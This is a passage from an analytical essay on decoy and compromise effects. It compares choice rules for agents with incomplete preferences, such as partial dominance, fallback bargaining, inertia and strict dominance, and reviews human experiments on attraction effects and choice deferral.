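Under partial dominance the decoy stops working. B now beats S, so it passes the test just as A does, and A gains nothing by also beating A−. E drops out because it beats nothing. Under Lombardi's rule the decoy works as before, since A beats S and A− while B beats only S. Fallback bargaining also picks A, with lower counts of 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for A− and 0 for S. E has the same effect under fallback bargaining as it had without S, leaving A with 2 and B with 1.

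Always listing its default protects an agent from decoys only if its tie-breaker depends on whether an option beats at least one other, not on how many it beats. Every offer worth considering should beat the default, so all such offers pass this test and a supplier cannot use decoys to favor one over another.

Even then, a decoy can defeat the protection. In the menu of S and E, neither option beats the other, and the agent may keep its default, S. Now suppose the menu also includes E−, a decoy that scores (11,0.5). E beats E−, but S does not, because the first evaluator gives S only a 3. Under partial dominance the agent now accepts only E, so it abandons S for an option that the second evaluator scores lower. Lombardi's rule and fallback bargaining give the same result. If A is also available, the agent takes A when E− is absent, but adding E− makes E an equal of A.

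To close the gap, the agent has to use its default as the standard other options must meet. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) adds inertia to partial dominance, so that an agent leaves its default only for an unbeaten option that beats the default. The agent then won't switch to E just because E beats E−. The same requirement blocks the chain of swaps from A to A−, because the agent holds A and B does not beat A.

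Gerasimou also considers an agent that can decline every offer, but does not compare the offers with what it already has. It takes an option only if nothing on the menu beats that option and the option beats something else on the menu. It therefore takes nothing when offered A and B, but takes A when the decoy A− is added. This fits an experimental finding that Gerasimou cites, that the attraction effect is stronger when people are free not to choose.

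### The axioms behind fallback bargaining

De Clippel and Eliaz prove that fallback bargaining is the only rule of its kind to satisfy five axioms. Their theorem covers two evaluators, each with a strict ranking that contains no ties. It also assumes that the labels of the options don't matter, that the two evaluators count equally, and that options outside the menu have no influence. The axioms are:

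- Efficiency: the agent never accepts an option that another option on the menu beats.
- Attraction: if at least one accepted option beats a newcomer, the agent afterwards accepts exactly those previously accepted options that beat it.
- No better compromise: the agent never accepts both x and y when the menu holds an option that lies between them on both rankings.
- Removing an alternative: if x is not the only accepted option, then removing x leaves at least one of the other accepted options acceptable.
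- Symmetry: if the agent accepts x and y, and removing some third option would eliminate x, then removing some third option would also eliminate y.

The axioms "attraction" and "no better compromise" come close to assuming the two effects. De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge this and describe both axioms as summaries of what most experimental subjects do. The theorem identifies the one rule that reproduces both effects while otherwise staying fairly consistent. Because the axioms describe how subjects behave, the theorem is not an argument that a sensible agent should respond to decoys.

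Dropping the "no better compromise" axiom allows the agent to add up the counts instead. Dropping the attraction axiom allows it to discard all beaten options first and apply fallback bargaining to the rest. It then accepts either A or B from {A, B, A−}, because A− is discarded before the counting starts. Extreme options can still sway it, so it picks A from {A, B, E}.

A further theorem restates the axioms in terms of choices alone, for an observer who cannot see the evaluators. If an agent uses fallback bargaining, its choices from pairs and triples determine its choices from every larger menu. They also reveal the two rankings, except that the observer cannot tell which evaluator holds which ranking, and some swaps between them leave every choice the same. With five options, a supplier who can see every option the agent would accept from each of the ten pairs and ten triples can predict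 what any decoy will do.

With three or more evaluators, the attraction axiom can fail. Suppose the options are A, B, W and a decoy D, which is intended to help A against B. From best to worst, the first evaluator ranks them A, W, B, D, the second A, D, B, W, and the third B, W, A, D. All three rank A above D, but the second ranks D above B. Without D, each of the other options comes last for one evaluator, so all three tie at 0. Adding D raises the lowest counts of both A and B to 1 and leaves W at 0, so W is eliminated and A and B remain tied.

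### Menus on which the rules disagree

Gerasimou compares partial dominance, Lombardi's rule and fallback bargaining on four menus of options with two attributes. The comparison omits the reference model because its predictions depend on which options serve as references, how they restrict the choice and which utility function the agent maximises. Because all three can vary, the model is easy to fit to past choices but hard to use for forecasting new ones.

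In the running example, the two effects conflict when the menu contains A, A−, B, B− and a middling option M that scores (6,6). M is unbeaten but beats nothing, so partial dominance and Lombardi's rule both exclude it and leave A or B. Under fallback bargaining, the compromise M wins because its lower count is 2, while A and B each have a lower count of 1.

Fallback bargaining can select a beaten option from a menu of A and the option that scores (9,0). A beats the other option if the unanimity rule allows a tie with one evaluator. But neither has anything below it on the first evaluator's ranking, so the lower of each option's two counts is 0, and the agent may take the worse one. This requires a tie on one attribute, which the strict rankings of de Clippel and Eliaz rule out. Evaluators that give marks out of ten, or pass and fail, often produce such ties, so an agent of this kind should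 discard beaten options before it counts.

The remaining two menus concern near-copies. When people choose between two different options, adding a third that resembles one of them sometimes leads people to choose the other, a pattern known as the similarity effect. None of the three rules predicts this effect, and fallback bargaining rules it out. In Gerasimou's example, the fallback agent accepts either of two options until a near-copy of one is added, and then accepts only the near-copy. The near-copy A′, which scores (8.9,5.1), has the same effect when added to {A, B}. It comes second on both rankings, so the agent always chooses it.

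Results like this follow from using ranks alone. De Clippel and Eliaz acknowledge that their agent would choose an option worth (2,2) over (100,1) and (1,100), simply because it lies between them, and that a person might well not. They sketch a version that takes distances into account. An option's score with an evaluator becomes the sum of its leads over every option that the evaluator places below it. The agent then maximises

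α × (lower score) + (1 − α) × (higher score),

where α is a number between 1/2 and 1 (and has nothing to do with Sen's property). Between those two extremes, an option worth (y,y) now wins only if y is greater than (200 − 199α)/(2 − α). At α = 1 anything above 1 is enough, while at α = 3/4 the compromise has to be worth more than 40.6.

In this version a decoy can backfire. From {A, B, A−}, A's scores are 5 and 1, and B's are 0 and 9. A wins only if α is above 0.8. Below that, the agent takes B, because B leads A− by five points on the second evaluator and A leads it by only one. E can also help either product. It helps A if α is above 2/3 and B if α is lower. A supplier who knows both evaluators' scores but not the weight α cannot tell whether adding A− or E will lead the agent to choose A or B.

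## Decoy effects measured in people

A typical decoy experiment asks people to choose between two products, each better than the other on one attribute. Some participants also see a third product, the decoy, which is worse than one of the pair. Researchers call the product that is better than the decoy the target and the other the competitor. With A− as the decoy, A is the target and B is the competitor.

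### The first experiments

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) introduced the design with 153 business students, who chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and photographic film. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and was rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while the other cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The table lists four decoys for the cheaper beer, each with the target's average gain from decoys in that position across the six products.

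| Decoy's price and quality | Compared with the target | Average gain in target's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, 40 | Same price, lower quality | 13 points |
| $1.80, 30 | Same price, much lower quality | 13 points |
| $2.20, 50 | Higher price, same quality | 4 points |
| $2.20, 40 | Higher price, lower quality | 8 points |

The overall gain was about 9 percentage points, ranging from 2 for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time.

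Only the last decoy in the table is, like A−, worse than its target on both attributes, so it is the only one its target beats under the strict unanimity rule.

The gains violate regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the share of people who choose an option already there. Regularity must hold if everyone has a complete, stable ranking without ties, even if their tastes differ, because a new option then changes a person's choice only if that person chooses it.

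In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) tested both the attraction and the compromise effect on 372 students. One attraction test used a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer rated 75. The cheaper beer's share was 31% without a decoy, 43% with a decoy that favoured it, and 19% with a decoy that favoured the other beer. In a test with cars, the corresponding shares for one car were 39%, 62% and 23%.

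Simonson told some of the students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. In this group, the difference between an option's share when the decoy was its own and its share when the decoy was its rival's was on average 17 points larger than among the other students. That fits the idea that people use the decoy as a reason, since "this one is clearly better than that one" is easy to defend to others.

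In the compromise tests, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle of the menu. For example, 48% of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of repair when it was the middle option, compared with 26% when it was at one end. Expecting to justify the choice made little difference in these tests.

Shares are harder to interpret in compromise experiments, because people do choose the extreme options. If E draws its buyers mainly from B, A's share rises relative to B's even though nobody has changed their preference between the two. Simonson avoided this problem in a test with calculator batteries by describing an extreme option but telling people it was unavailable. A battery with a 12-hour life and a 2% risk of corrosion had a 66% share when the unavailable option put it in the middle, and 40% when a different unavailable option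 put its rival in the middle. So a phantom can influence people's choices even if they know from the start that they can't have it.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

Most of the early studies described each product by two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies, with 68 to 681 people in each, in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. None of the studies produced an attraction effect. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks, and some also tasted a watered-down grape drink. Adding the watered-down drink reduced the share who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%, which was marginally significant. Frederick and colleagues call this reversal a repulsion effect.

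They then presented the same choices in both formats. In the first gamble study, the target was a 28% chance of $516, the competitor a 73% chance of $197, and the decoy a 23% chance of $507. Some participants read the chances as percentages and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, participants saw either a quality rating or a sample image.

| Choice | Target's share with numbers, without and with decoy | Target's share with pictures, without and with decoy |
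|---|---|---|
| Gambles (507 people) | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| Gambles (791 people) | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Televisions (240 people) | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

The repulsion effect for televisions did not recur in a follow-up with 4,033 web users, although the decoy again worked only with numbers. In another study, people rated the images themselves. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% among those who rated them before choosing, but had no significant effect among those who rated them afterwards. Thinking in numbers may therefore be enough to restore some of the effect, but the same procedure did not restore any of it for gambles.

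Two other teams had trouble finding the effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce it with 23 kinds of product, which yielded 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than the power of the studies would predict. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect. *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2020) found no effect when people chose among films.

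In 2014, Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the early failures by arguing that a decoy should have little effect if people already prefer one of the two main options, don't notice that the target beats the decoy, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. Simonson objected to one of Yang and Lynn's tests, which used T-bone steaks as decoys for porterhouse steaks. According to *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017), he argued that not everyone knows a T-bone is supposed to be inferior, and that some people might prefer it.

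These conditions are reasonable, but they also make it easy to explain away a failed replication. The film study is harder to dismiss because, according to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), it met all of Huber and colleagues' conditions.

Later experiments suggest that how people perceive an attribute matters more than whether it is shown as a number or a picture. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguish visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as a bottle's size, from those they perceive as kinds, such as its colour. In one experiment, 1,456 people chose between a big bottle of olive oil and a cheaper small one. The decoy was the same size and price as one of these but contained less oil. A big decoy raised the big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and a small decoy raised the small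 bottle's from 57.5% to 80.1%. These gains are larger than most in the original experiments. The effect remained when the researchers added price tags, and when they placed the competitor between the target and its decoy.

Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) also reports attraction effects in two experiments that showed options as points on a scatterplot, though a third experiment was inconclusive.

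Brendl and colleagues found repulsion effects in experiments with 6,005 adults when the attributes were qualitative. They suggest that a shopper who sees one white shirt and two blue ones may treat the blue shirts as a single category, so the flaws of the worse one count against the better one.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* adds the condition that people must see the decoy as worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Suppose the task is to pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If people compare widths and heights separately, the competitor doesn't beat the decoy, because the decoy is wider. If they compare areas, both options beat the decoy by 50 to 40, so the decoy favours neither. Likewise, A− favours neither A nor B if an agent adds up its evaluators'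 scores, because A− gets 12 points and A and B get 14 each.

Earlier studies had found repulsion effects with rectangles arranged in a triangle. The 2025 experiments found no overall effect with that arrangement, but they found an attraction effect with star-like shapes. With those shapes, the decoy's inferiority to the target was much clearer than its inferiority to the competitor.

### Group shares and individual choices

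Most of these experiments show different people different menus, so they measure only the net change in each option's share. Simonson's decoy raised the cheaper beer's share from 31% to 43%. That 12-point rise could mean that 12% of students would have switched to the beer and none away from it, or that 30% would have switched to it and 18% away. Many students may instead have been undecided and chosen partly at random, with the decoy slightly raising each one's chance of picking the cheaper beer.

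Huber and colleagues measured individual reversals more directly by asking 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later without the decoys. Excluding cases where a student chose the decoy, 432 of 541 pairs of answers were the same both times. In 69 cases a student chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, and in 40 cases the student did the opposite. Attraction cannot explain those 40, so they roughly indicate how often students changed their minds for other reasons. Subtracting them from the 69 leaves 29 cases, about 5% of the total, to attribute to the decoy.

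By this measure the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller difference than the 9 points between groups. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect. Even so, a shift in group shares is poor evidence about what any one person would have done.

### Is incomparability the cause?

Someone who can't rank A and B may welcome the decoy as a way to choose between them. Ariely and Wallsten (1995) proposed in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* that people actively look for dominance because it simplifies the task.

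But a decoy could also work by changing how much people care about each attribute. In the running example, A− widens the range of the second evaluator's scores from 5–9 to 4–9. If a gap seems smaller against a wider range, B's four-point lead on that evaluator counts for less. On this account, people may have a complete ranking of the options on every menu, and the decoy changes that ranking.

A decoy that widens the range even more should then have a stronger effect. The 1982 results counted against this prediction, since the decoy rated 30 did no better than the one rated 40. Castillo tested the prediction directly with 207 subjects, each of whom made 28 choices between gambles and then played one of them for money. One pair offered a 60% chance of £9.50 or a 40% chance of £17. Adding a 45% chance of £2 doubled the range of prizes, from £7.50 to £15. This decoy had a smaller prize than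 either gamble, but its odds were worse only than the first gamble's. With other pairs, Castillo used decoys that doubled the range but were worse than both gambles.

The table shows the effect of each kind of decoy in percentage points. The first column of results compares groups who saw decoys for different gambles. The other two columns compare the same people's choices from both menus, and give the share who switched in the direction of the decoys minus the share who switched the other way.

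| Decoy | Different people | Same people, safer gamble's decoy first | Same people, riskier gamble's decoy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse than one gamble | 6.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| Doubles the range, worse than one gamble | 4.6 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Doubles the range, worse than both | −3.8 | −9.1 | 1.3 |

Doubling the range did not strengthen the effect, and there was no attraction effect when both gambles dominated the decoy. These results support the view that people respond to the dominance itself, but they don't explain why the last row is partly negative. Castillo attributes this to people giving more weight to an attribute when its range grew, the opposite of what the range account assumed. Part of the −9.1 may also come from a general drift towards safer gambles during the session, but this cannot account for the −3.8 between groups, which is only marginally significant.

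The ordinary attraction effect was also small, averaging about 7 points within subjects, compared with about 24 in an earlier gambling experiment by Kaisa Herne. Castillo classed 100 of the 207 subjects as consistent because they always or nearly always chose the same gamble on both occasions. Another 68 tended to follow decoys that were worse than one gamble but not those that were worse than both, as the dominance account predicts, and only three fitted the range account.

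This makes it more plausible that people without a clear preference choose the dominating option, but Castillo did not measure whether the subjects could rank the gambles. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) observe that research on the effect has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the main options. Such people might have incomplete preferences, but they might also have a complete ranking in which the main options are nearly tied, or one they haven't worked out yet.

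The small-improvement test could help to distinguish indifference from incomparability. An experimenter would find people who sometimes choose A and sometimes B, improve one option slightly, and see who then always chooses it. If decoys mainly influenced the people whose choices the improvement did not settle, that would be much better evidence for incomparability. Castillo notes that few experimenters check for indifference, so even the first step of this test is rare.

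Decoys can also work on people whose preferences are complete. Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, model a shopper who ranks every option but doesn't notice all of them. Each option has a fixed chance of being noticed, and noticing one can bring another to mind. Suppose the shopper notices A half the time and A− half the time, independently, and that noticing A− brings A to mind. Adding A− then raises the chance that the shopper considers A from 1/2 to 3/4, and A's sales rise although the ranking hasn't changed. If A− instead brought B to mind, and the shopper preferred B to A, A would lose sales, so the model can produce repulsion as well as attraction.

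### Larger menus

In the same model, each extra option has less effect as the menu grows. A second decoy that the shopper also notices half the time raises the chance of considering A only from 3/4 to 7/8. Li and colleagues call this a diminishing menu effect.

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the attraction effect on much larger menus, using 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on a wine app. On menus where one of the two beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, shoppers' preferences shifted towards it by roughly 1%.

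These menus held between 5 and 20 wines, and the shift was far smaller than in most laboratory studies that found an effect. But this study differed from the laboratory ones in other ways too. Devine and colleagues had to infer each menu from what other customers bought in the same shop that day, and nobody assigned the menus at random. An average of many wines is also a much less obvious decoy than one inferior bottle. To isolate the effect of menu size, an experiment would have to keep the target, competitor and decoy the same and vary only the number of other options.

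### Implications for agents that read scores

People show the attraction effect most reliably when each option is presented as a pair of scores, a format that an agent may also receive. Rath and Marupudi (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, describe this as the consensus in the field. For a designer, this matters most directly when a person has to approve the agent's choice. If that person sees a table of scores for A, B and the decoy A−, the decoy may influence their decision even if it did not influence the agent. The designer can prevent this by having the agent remove beaten options before it shows anyone the list.

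The designer can't use the human results to predict whether or how strongly the agent will respond to decoys. That depends on the agent's tie-breaker, which can't be inferred from the 9-point average from 1982 because that average combines the choices of many people with different tastes.

But a designer can test an agent more cleanly than a psychologist can test a person. The designer can reset the agent to the same state before showing it each menu: A and B alone, then with A−, then with B−. The agent therefore can't remember its earlier answers or drift towards safer choices. If the agent is deterministic, a single change between A and B across these menus is a genuine reversal. If it picks at random, the designer needs repeated runs to estimate how much its probabilities change. As a control, the designer can add an option that both A and B beat, such as S, to test whether the agent is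 responding to the decoy's position or merely to having a third option.

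## Menus that keep an agent at its default

In a typical decoy experiment, people must choose one of the products. If an agent can decline, the supplier could also try to make it take nothing and stay with its default.

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) uses this story to introduce a version of the strict-dominance rule. An agent that follows the rule takes A from {S, A}, but keeps S if the supplier adds B, even though both evaluators prefer A and B to S. If the supplier then removes B, the agent takes A again.

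### Blocking and unblocking an option

To block A, a supplier can add any option that A does not beat. The added option can be good, like B, or bad. An option that scores (0,6) is worse than S according to the first evaluator, but the second gives it one point more than A, which is enough to keep the agent at S. The near-copy A′, which scores (8.9,5.1), also blocks A, so a seller who lists two versions of the same product may stop the agent from buying either. Under the strict version of unanimity, even an exact duplicate of A blocks it, but Gerasimou's agent only needs an option to be at least as good as everything else, so it would accept either duplicate.

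Disagreement about options that A beats is harmless. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) makes a similar distinction for people who find incomparable options unpleasant. A vegetarian who cannot rank chicken and turkey may not mind a menu with both, but may well mind one with two vegetarian dishes that are hard to compare.

To get the agent to take A, the supplier hides every option that A does not beat. The agent takes an offer only if it is the sole unbeaten option, so the limits on electoral control apply here too. Hiding other options never makes the agent give up A, and adding options never makes it take one it had refused. Adding the decoy A− therefore doesn't help, and the agent still keeps S when the menu is {S, A, B, A−}. An addition can get the agent to act only if the new option itself beats all the others, as one scoring (10,10)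 would.

With only A and B, the supplier can get any of three results. It sells A by offering A alone, sells B by offering B alone, and keeps the agent at S by offering both. So even a supplier that must list A can prevent the agent from taking it by also listing B. Gerasimou points out that refusing in this way protects the agent from money pumps. The most the agent can lose is the improvement it would otherwise have made.

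Whether such an agent is inconsistent depends partly on how an observer records its refusals. If S counts as an ordinary option, the agent picks A over S from one menu and S over A from another. Gerasimou prefers to record a refusal as no choice. The remaining choices then satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent that picks x and rejects y from one menu never picks y from another menu that contains x. Recording refusals this way is reasonable for studying the agent's preferences, but it doesn't matter to the supplier, because the agent ends up with S either way.

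### Two meanings of "all models agree"

Suppose a designer tells an agent to act only when all its models agree. The instruction has at least two readings:

- All the models agree that some option is better than the default. There is an x with u_i(x) > u_i(S) for every i.
- All the models agree on which option is best. There is an x with u_i(x) > u_i(y) for every i and every other y on the menu.

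The first reading gives inertia and the second gives strict dominance. The two rules lead to the same choice when there is only one offer, so a designer who tests the agent on one offer at a time cannot tell which rule it follows.

Under the first reading, inertia, A and B both beat S, so an agent offered both needs some way to pick between them, such as fixed weights on the two evaluators. Adding B can therefore change what the agent takes but cannot stop it from acting, and a supplier who wants it to keep S has to withhold every offer that beats S. Under the second reading, the agent refuses both. Gerasimou distinguishes Bewley's rule from strict dominance in the same way. Bewley's agent keeps its default if nothing beats it, whereas a strict-dominance agent may keep a default that every other option beats.

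The second condition also gets harder to meet as the menu grows. Suppose that n offers all beat the default and that each evaluator ranks them independently and at random. Two evaluators then share a favourite with probability 1/n, and three with probability 1/n². With five offers, that is 20% and 4%. Real evaluators usually agree more often than this, but adding offers still makes agreement less likely unless the new ones are clearly better or clearly worse than the existing ones. Under inertia, by contrast, each extra offer gives the agent another chance to find something that beats S.

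### Decoys that end a refusal

Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, treats two kinds of default differently. Someone who already has an insurance policy can compare it with the policies on offer, and switches only to one that beats it and that no other policy beats. Someone with no insurance has no existing policy to compare with the offers. This buyer follows partial dominance with deferral, taking an offer only if no other offer beats it and it beats at least one other.

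The buyer therefore declines only when no offer beats any other. In the table, the agent holds S throughout, but in the last column it doesn't compare the offers with S. E− is the decoy for E that scores (11,0.5).

| Offers | Strict dominance | Inertia, unbeaten options only | Partial dominance with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | S | A or B | S |
| A, B, E | S | A or B | S |
| A, B, A− | S | A or B | A |
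| A, B, E, E− | S | A or B | E |
| A, B and an option scoring (10,10) | (10,10) | (10,10) | (10,10) |

The decoy A− now determines whether the agent acts as well as which option it takes. The supplier's methods also have the opposite effects from those they have under strict dominance. Adding options can end a refusal but never cause one, because once one offer beats another, further offers cannot change that. If the supplier hides A−, the agent returns to S.

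The fourth row is dangerous because the presence of E− on the menu leads the agent to leave its default for E, even though E does not beat S. The same happens under partial dominance without deferral, but not under either of the other two rules in the table.

Under the formula, the agent declines A when it is the only offer, because there is no other option for A to beat, but accepts A when A− is also offered. Gerasimou assumes that people would take either option if it were the only one, as Schelling would have. An agent built on this model would need a separate rule for single offers.

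Dhar and Simonson reported in 2003 that the attraction effect is stronger and the compromise effect weaker when people are free not to choose, and Gerasimou argues that the model accounts for both findings. In the table, adding E to A and B leaves the agent at S. However, most of the evidence on deferral comes from hypothetical questionnaires, in which people give up nothing by declining.

### People who are free to decline

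The idea that conflict leads people to put off choosing goes back to *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir 1992). The paper reports several studies in which people became more likely to defer, or to take the default, when the experimenters enlarged or improved the set of options. In one, people were more likely to keep a sum of money when they could swap it for either of two kinds of pen than when they could swap it for only one kind. Later replications, with 26,703 participants in all, cast doubt on whether these effects are reliable.

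Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested deferral with real goods. They picked five headsets with similar prices and different strengths, and showed subjects all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group of 128 had to choose from every menu, while another of 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one subject in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

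About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of their menus. The people who could defer were also more consistent, with 71% satisfying the weak axiom compared with 57% of those who had to choose. This difference was significant at the 5% level only when Costa-Gomes and colleagues pooled the two experiments. Forced choice seems to have reduced consistency most among people who scored high on an indecisiveness questionnaire, of whom 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they did not.

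The strict-dominance model fitted 81% of the 54 subjects who deferred better than ordinary utility maximisation did, and it matched every decision of 30% of them. One subject behaved as the running example would suggest, taking headset v when the alternatives were w and y, z when the alternatives were w and y, and nothing when v and z were both on the menu.

The 81% is less impressive than it sounds. Utility maximisation, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues define it, doesn't allow deferral, so each deferral counts as an error against it, and they fitted no other model of deferral to individual subjects. In the first experiment, 58 people also deferred on at least one menu with a single headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because declining a lone headset only cost money. They report that their main results are stronger when the excluded subjects are included.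 But 58 is a large number compared with the 86 who remained in that group, and conflict between headsets cannot explain why those 58 declined a lone one. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not screen such people out of it.

Subjects deferred about as often on menus of three, four or five headsets as on pairs. This is compatible with strict dominance, since a larger menu may include a headset that beats the rest, but it does not support the idea that the number of options alone puts people off. Curiosity does not seem to explain deferral either, because deferral rates were similar in the first experiment, where subjects could try the headsets before their final choice, and in the second, where they could not.

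### Larger menus and limited attention

*Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets* (Dean, 2008) tested larger menus, with up to 20 lotteries, which subjects at New York University played for real money. Subjects first picked one of three lotteries, and their pick became the default on the next screen, where they could keep it or switch. Two of the three were so poor that nearly everyone picked the third, which Dean intended as the default.

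In the first experiment, 35 subjects chose from menus of 3, 12 and 20 lotteries. The default paid $20 with a 20% chance and $4 otherwise. As the menu grew, 13 subjects changed their choices only by moving to the default, 17 stayed consistent and 5 changed in other ways. When another 16 people saw the same menus without a default, only 2 moved towards the lottery that had been the default for the first group.

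Strict dominance could produce this, since each new lottery might be one that the subject's favourite does not beat. So Dean added lotteries that were plainly worse than one of the two main ones, which should have no effect under strict dominance. Suppose the default is y. If the agent prefers x to y, then x also beats every added lottery, because each is worse than x or worse than y, and the agent still takes x. If the agent does not prefer x to y, it keeps y on both menus.

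People did not behave this way. With two lotteries on the menu, making the riskier one the default raised the share of people choosing it from 37% to 47%. With ten inferior lotteries added, it raised the share from 50% to 100%. People were more likely to keep the riskier default on the larger menu, but no more likely to keep the safer one. The groups had only 17 to 20 people each.

In *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016) report further results from the same series of experiments. Sixty-six subjects chose between a default and one alternative, and also from a menu that added 18 inferior lotteries to those two options.

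| Choices from 2 and from 20 lotteries | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Same lottery both times | 39 (59%) |
| Alternative from 2, default from 20 | 19 (29%) |
| Default from 2, alternative from 20 | 4 (6%) |
| An inferior lottery from 20 | 4 (6%) |

If people had been picking at random between the two good lotteries, the two kinds of switch should have been about equally common.

Dean and colleagues explain the pattern by limited attention. Their chooser can rank every option but may overlook some of them, and overlooks more as the menu grows. The default always gets noticed. From a menu M with default x, the person takes the best option in

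(N(M) ∪ {x}) ∩ Q(x),

where N(M) is the set of options the person notices and Q(x) is the set the person is willing to consider while holding x.

This gives a supplier a different way to block A. An agent that reads only the first ten listings will keep S if ten options scoring (2,2) come before A. Those options have no effect on a strict-dominance agent that reads the whole menu, because A beats them all. To block A for that agent, the supplier needs only one option that A does not beat.

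Another experiment shows why the model needs Q(x). The options were $6 for certain, an even chance of $4 or $9, and an 80% chance of $4 with a 20% chance of $20. Without a default, 4 of 23 people chose this last lottery, the riskiest option. When the even chance of $4 or $9 was the default, 16 of 32 did. Neither strict dominance nor inattention alone can explain this, because under either one a default can only draw choices to itself. Inertia can explain it if Q(x) contains only x and the options that beat x. For example, an agent whose tie-breaker favours E over A takes E when it has no default, but takes A when it holds S, because E doesn't beat S.

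Dean and colleagues' model is consistent with 88% of the subjects in the table, but it allows the two most common patterns, so this figure is not comparable with the 81% for the headsets. None of these studies fitted both strict dominance and limited attention to the same people's choices and deferrals.

Adding a clearly superior option is another way to separate the explanations. Gerasimou (2016) also describes an agent that ranks every option but declines whenever a menu is too complex. Adding an option that scores (10,10) makes the menu no simpler, so this agent still declines, but a strict-dominance agent would take the new option. Reviews that Gerasimou cites suggest that people do tend to start choosing again when a clearly superior option is added. That favours incomparability, or at least counts against a fixed limit on complexity. By contrast, people retreated to the default when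 Dean added inferior lotteries, which favours limited attention. Anyone who can query an agent repeatedly can run both tests on it.

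## Controlling the order and packaging of offers

A supplier that must show an agent every option can still choose the order. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, and the agent must accept or refuse each before it sees the next. An inertial agent that starts at S keeps whichever of A and B is offered first.

The opening offer doesn't have to be good. The agent accepts A− because it beats S. The agent then refuses B because the first evaluator gives B a 5 and A− an 8, so B does not beat A−. If the supplier never offers A, the agent stays at A−. Even opening with an option that scores (5.5, 3.5) would make the agent refuse B, and A would still beat that option. A supplier whose product isn't ready yet can use an offer like this to keep the agent from choosing B until A is available.

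### How far early offers can lock an agent in

Under the unanimity rule, lock-in has two limits. Each option the agent accepts beats the one it gives up, so the agent always ends with S or something that beats S, and no order of offers can bring it to E.

The agent also never ends with an option that another offer beats. Suppose some offer W beats the agent's final option F. The agent cannot have accepted W and later moved to F, because every move is an improvement. If it refused W while holding some option V, then F is either V or something that beats V. In both cases W beats V, so the agent would have accepted W.

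A supplier that must show every option can therefore use the order only to choose among the unbeaten options that beat S, by offering its favourite first. To leave the agent at A−, it must also withhold A.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, give a general framework for such effects. Their agent picks one option from every list, and may pick differently if the same options are reordered. In one of their examples, the agent stores the first option in a "register" and replaces the stored option with any later one that "rejects" it. Inertia works this way if S starts in the register and "rejects" means "beats". The same procedure can describe an agent that has a complete ranking and gives a bonus to whatever it already holds. Güney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, also models an agent that compares the current survivor with the next option on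 the list.

Rubinstein and Salant then ask when an agent can divide a list without changing its choice. Their condition, path independence applied to lists, is that choosing between the winners of two parts must give the same result as going through the whole list. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that deleting an option the agent didn't choose never changes its choice. Only agents with a complete ranking satisfy these requirements. For them, the order only breaks ties, and within any group of equally good options, ties must always go to the first or always to the last.

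An inertial agent with incomplete preferences fails both requirements. If it starts at S and sees A−, B and A in that order, it takes A−, refuses B and ends with A. If the supplier deletes A− from the list, the agent ends with B. So including A− can change whether the agent ends with A or B, even though the agent never ends with A− itself.

Splitting the list between copies of an agent does more damage. Suppose two copies of a shopping agent start at S. One is offered A− and returns it. The other is offered B and then A, refuses A, and returns B. If the agent then compares A− and B in that order, it keeps A−, although A was on the list and beats it. The agent is guaranteed to end with an unbeaten option only if the same agent goes through all the offers in turn.

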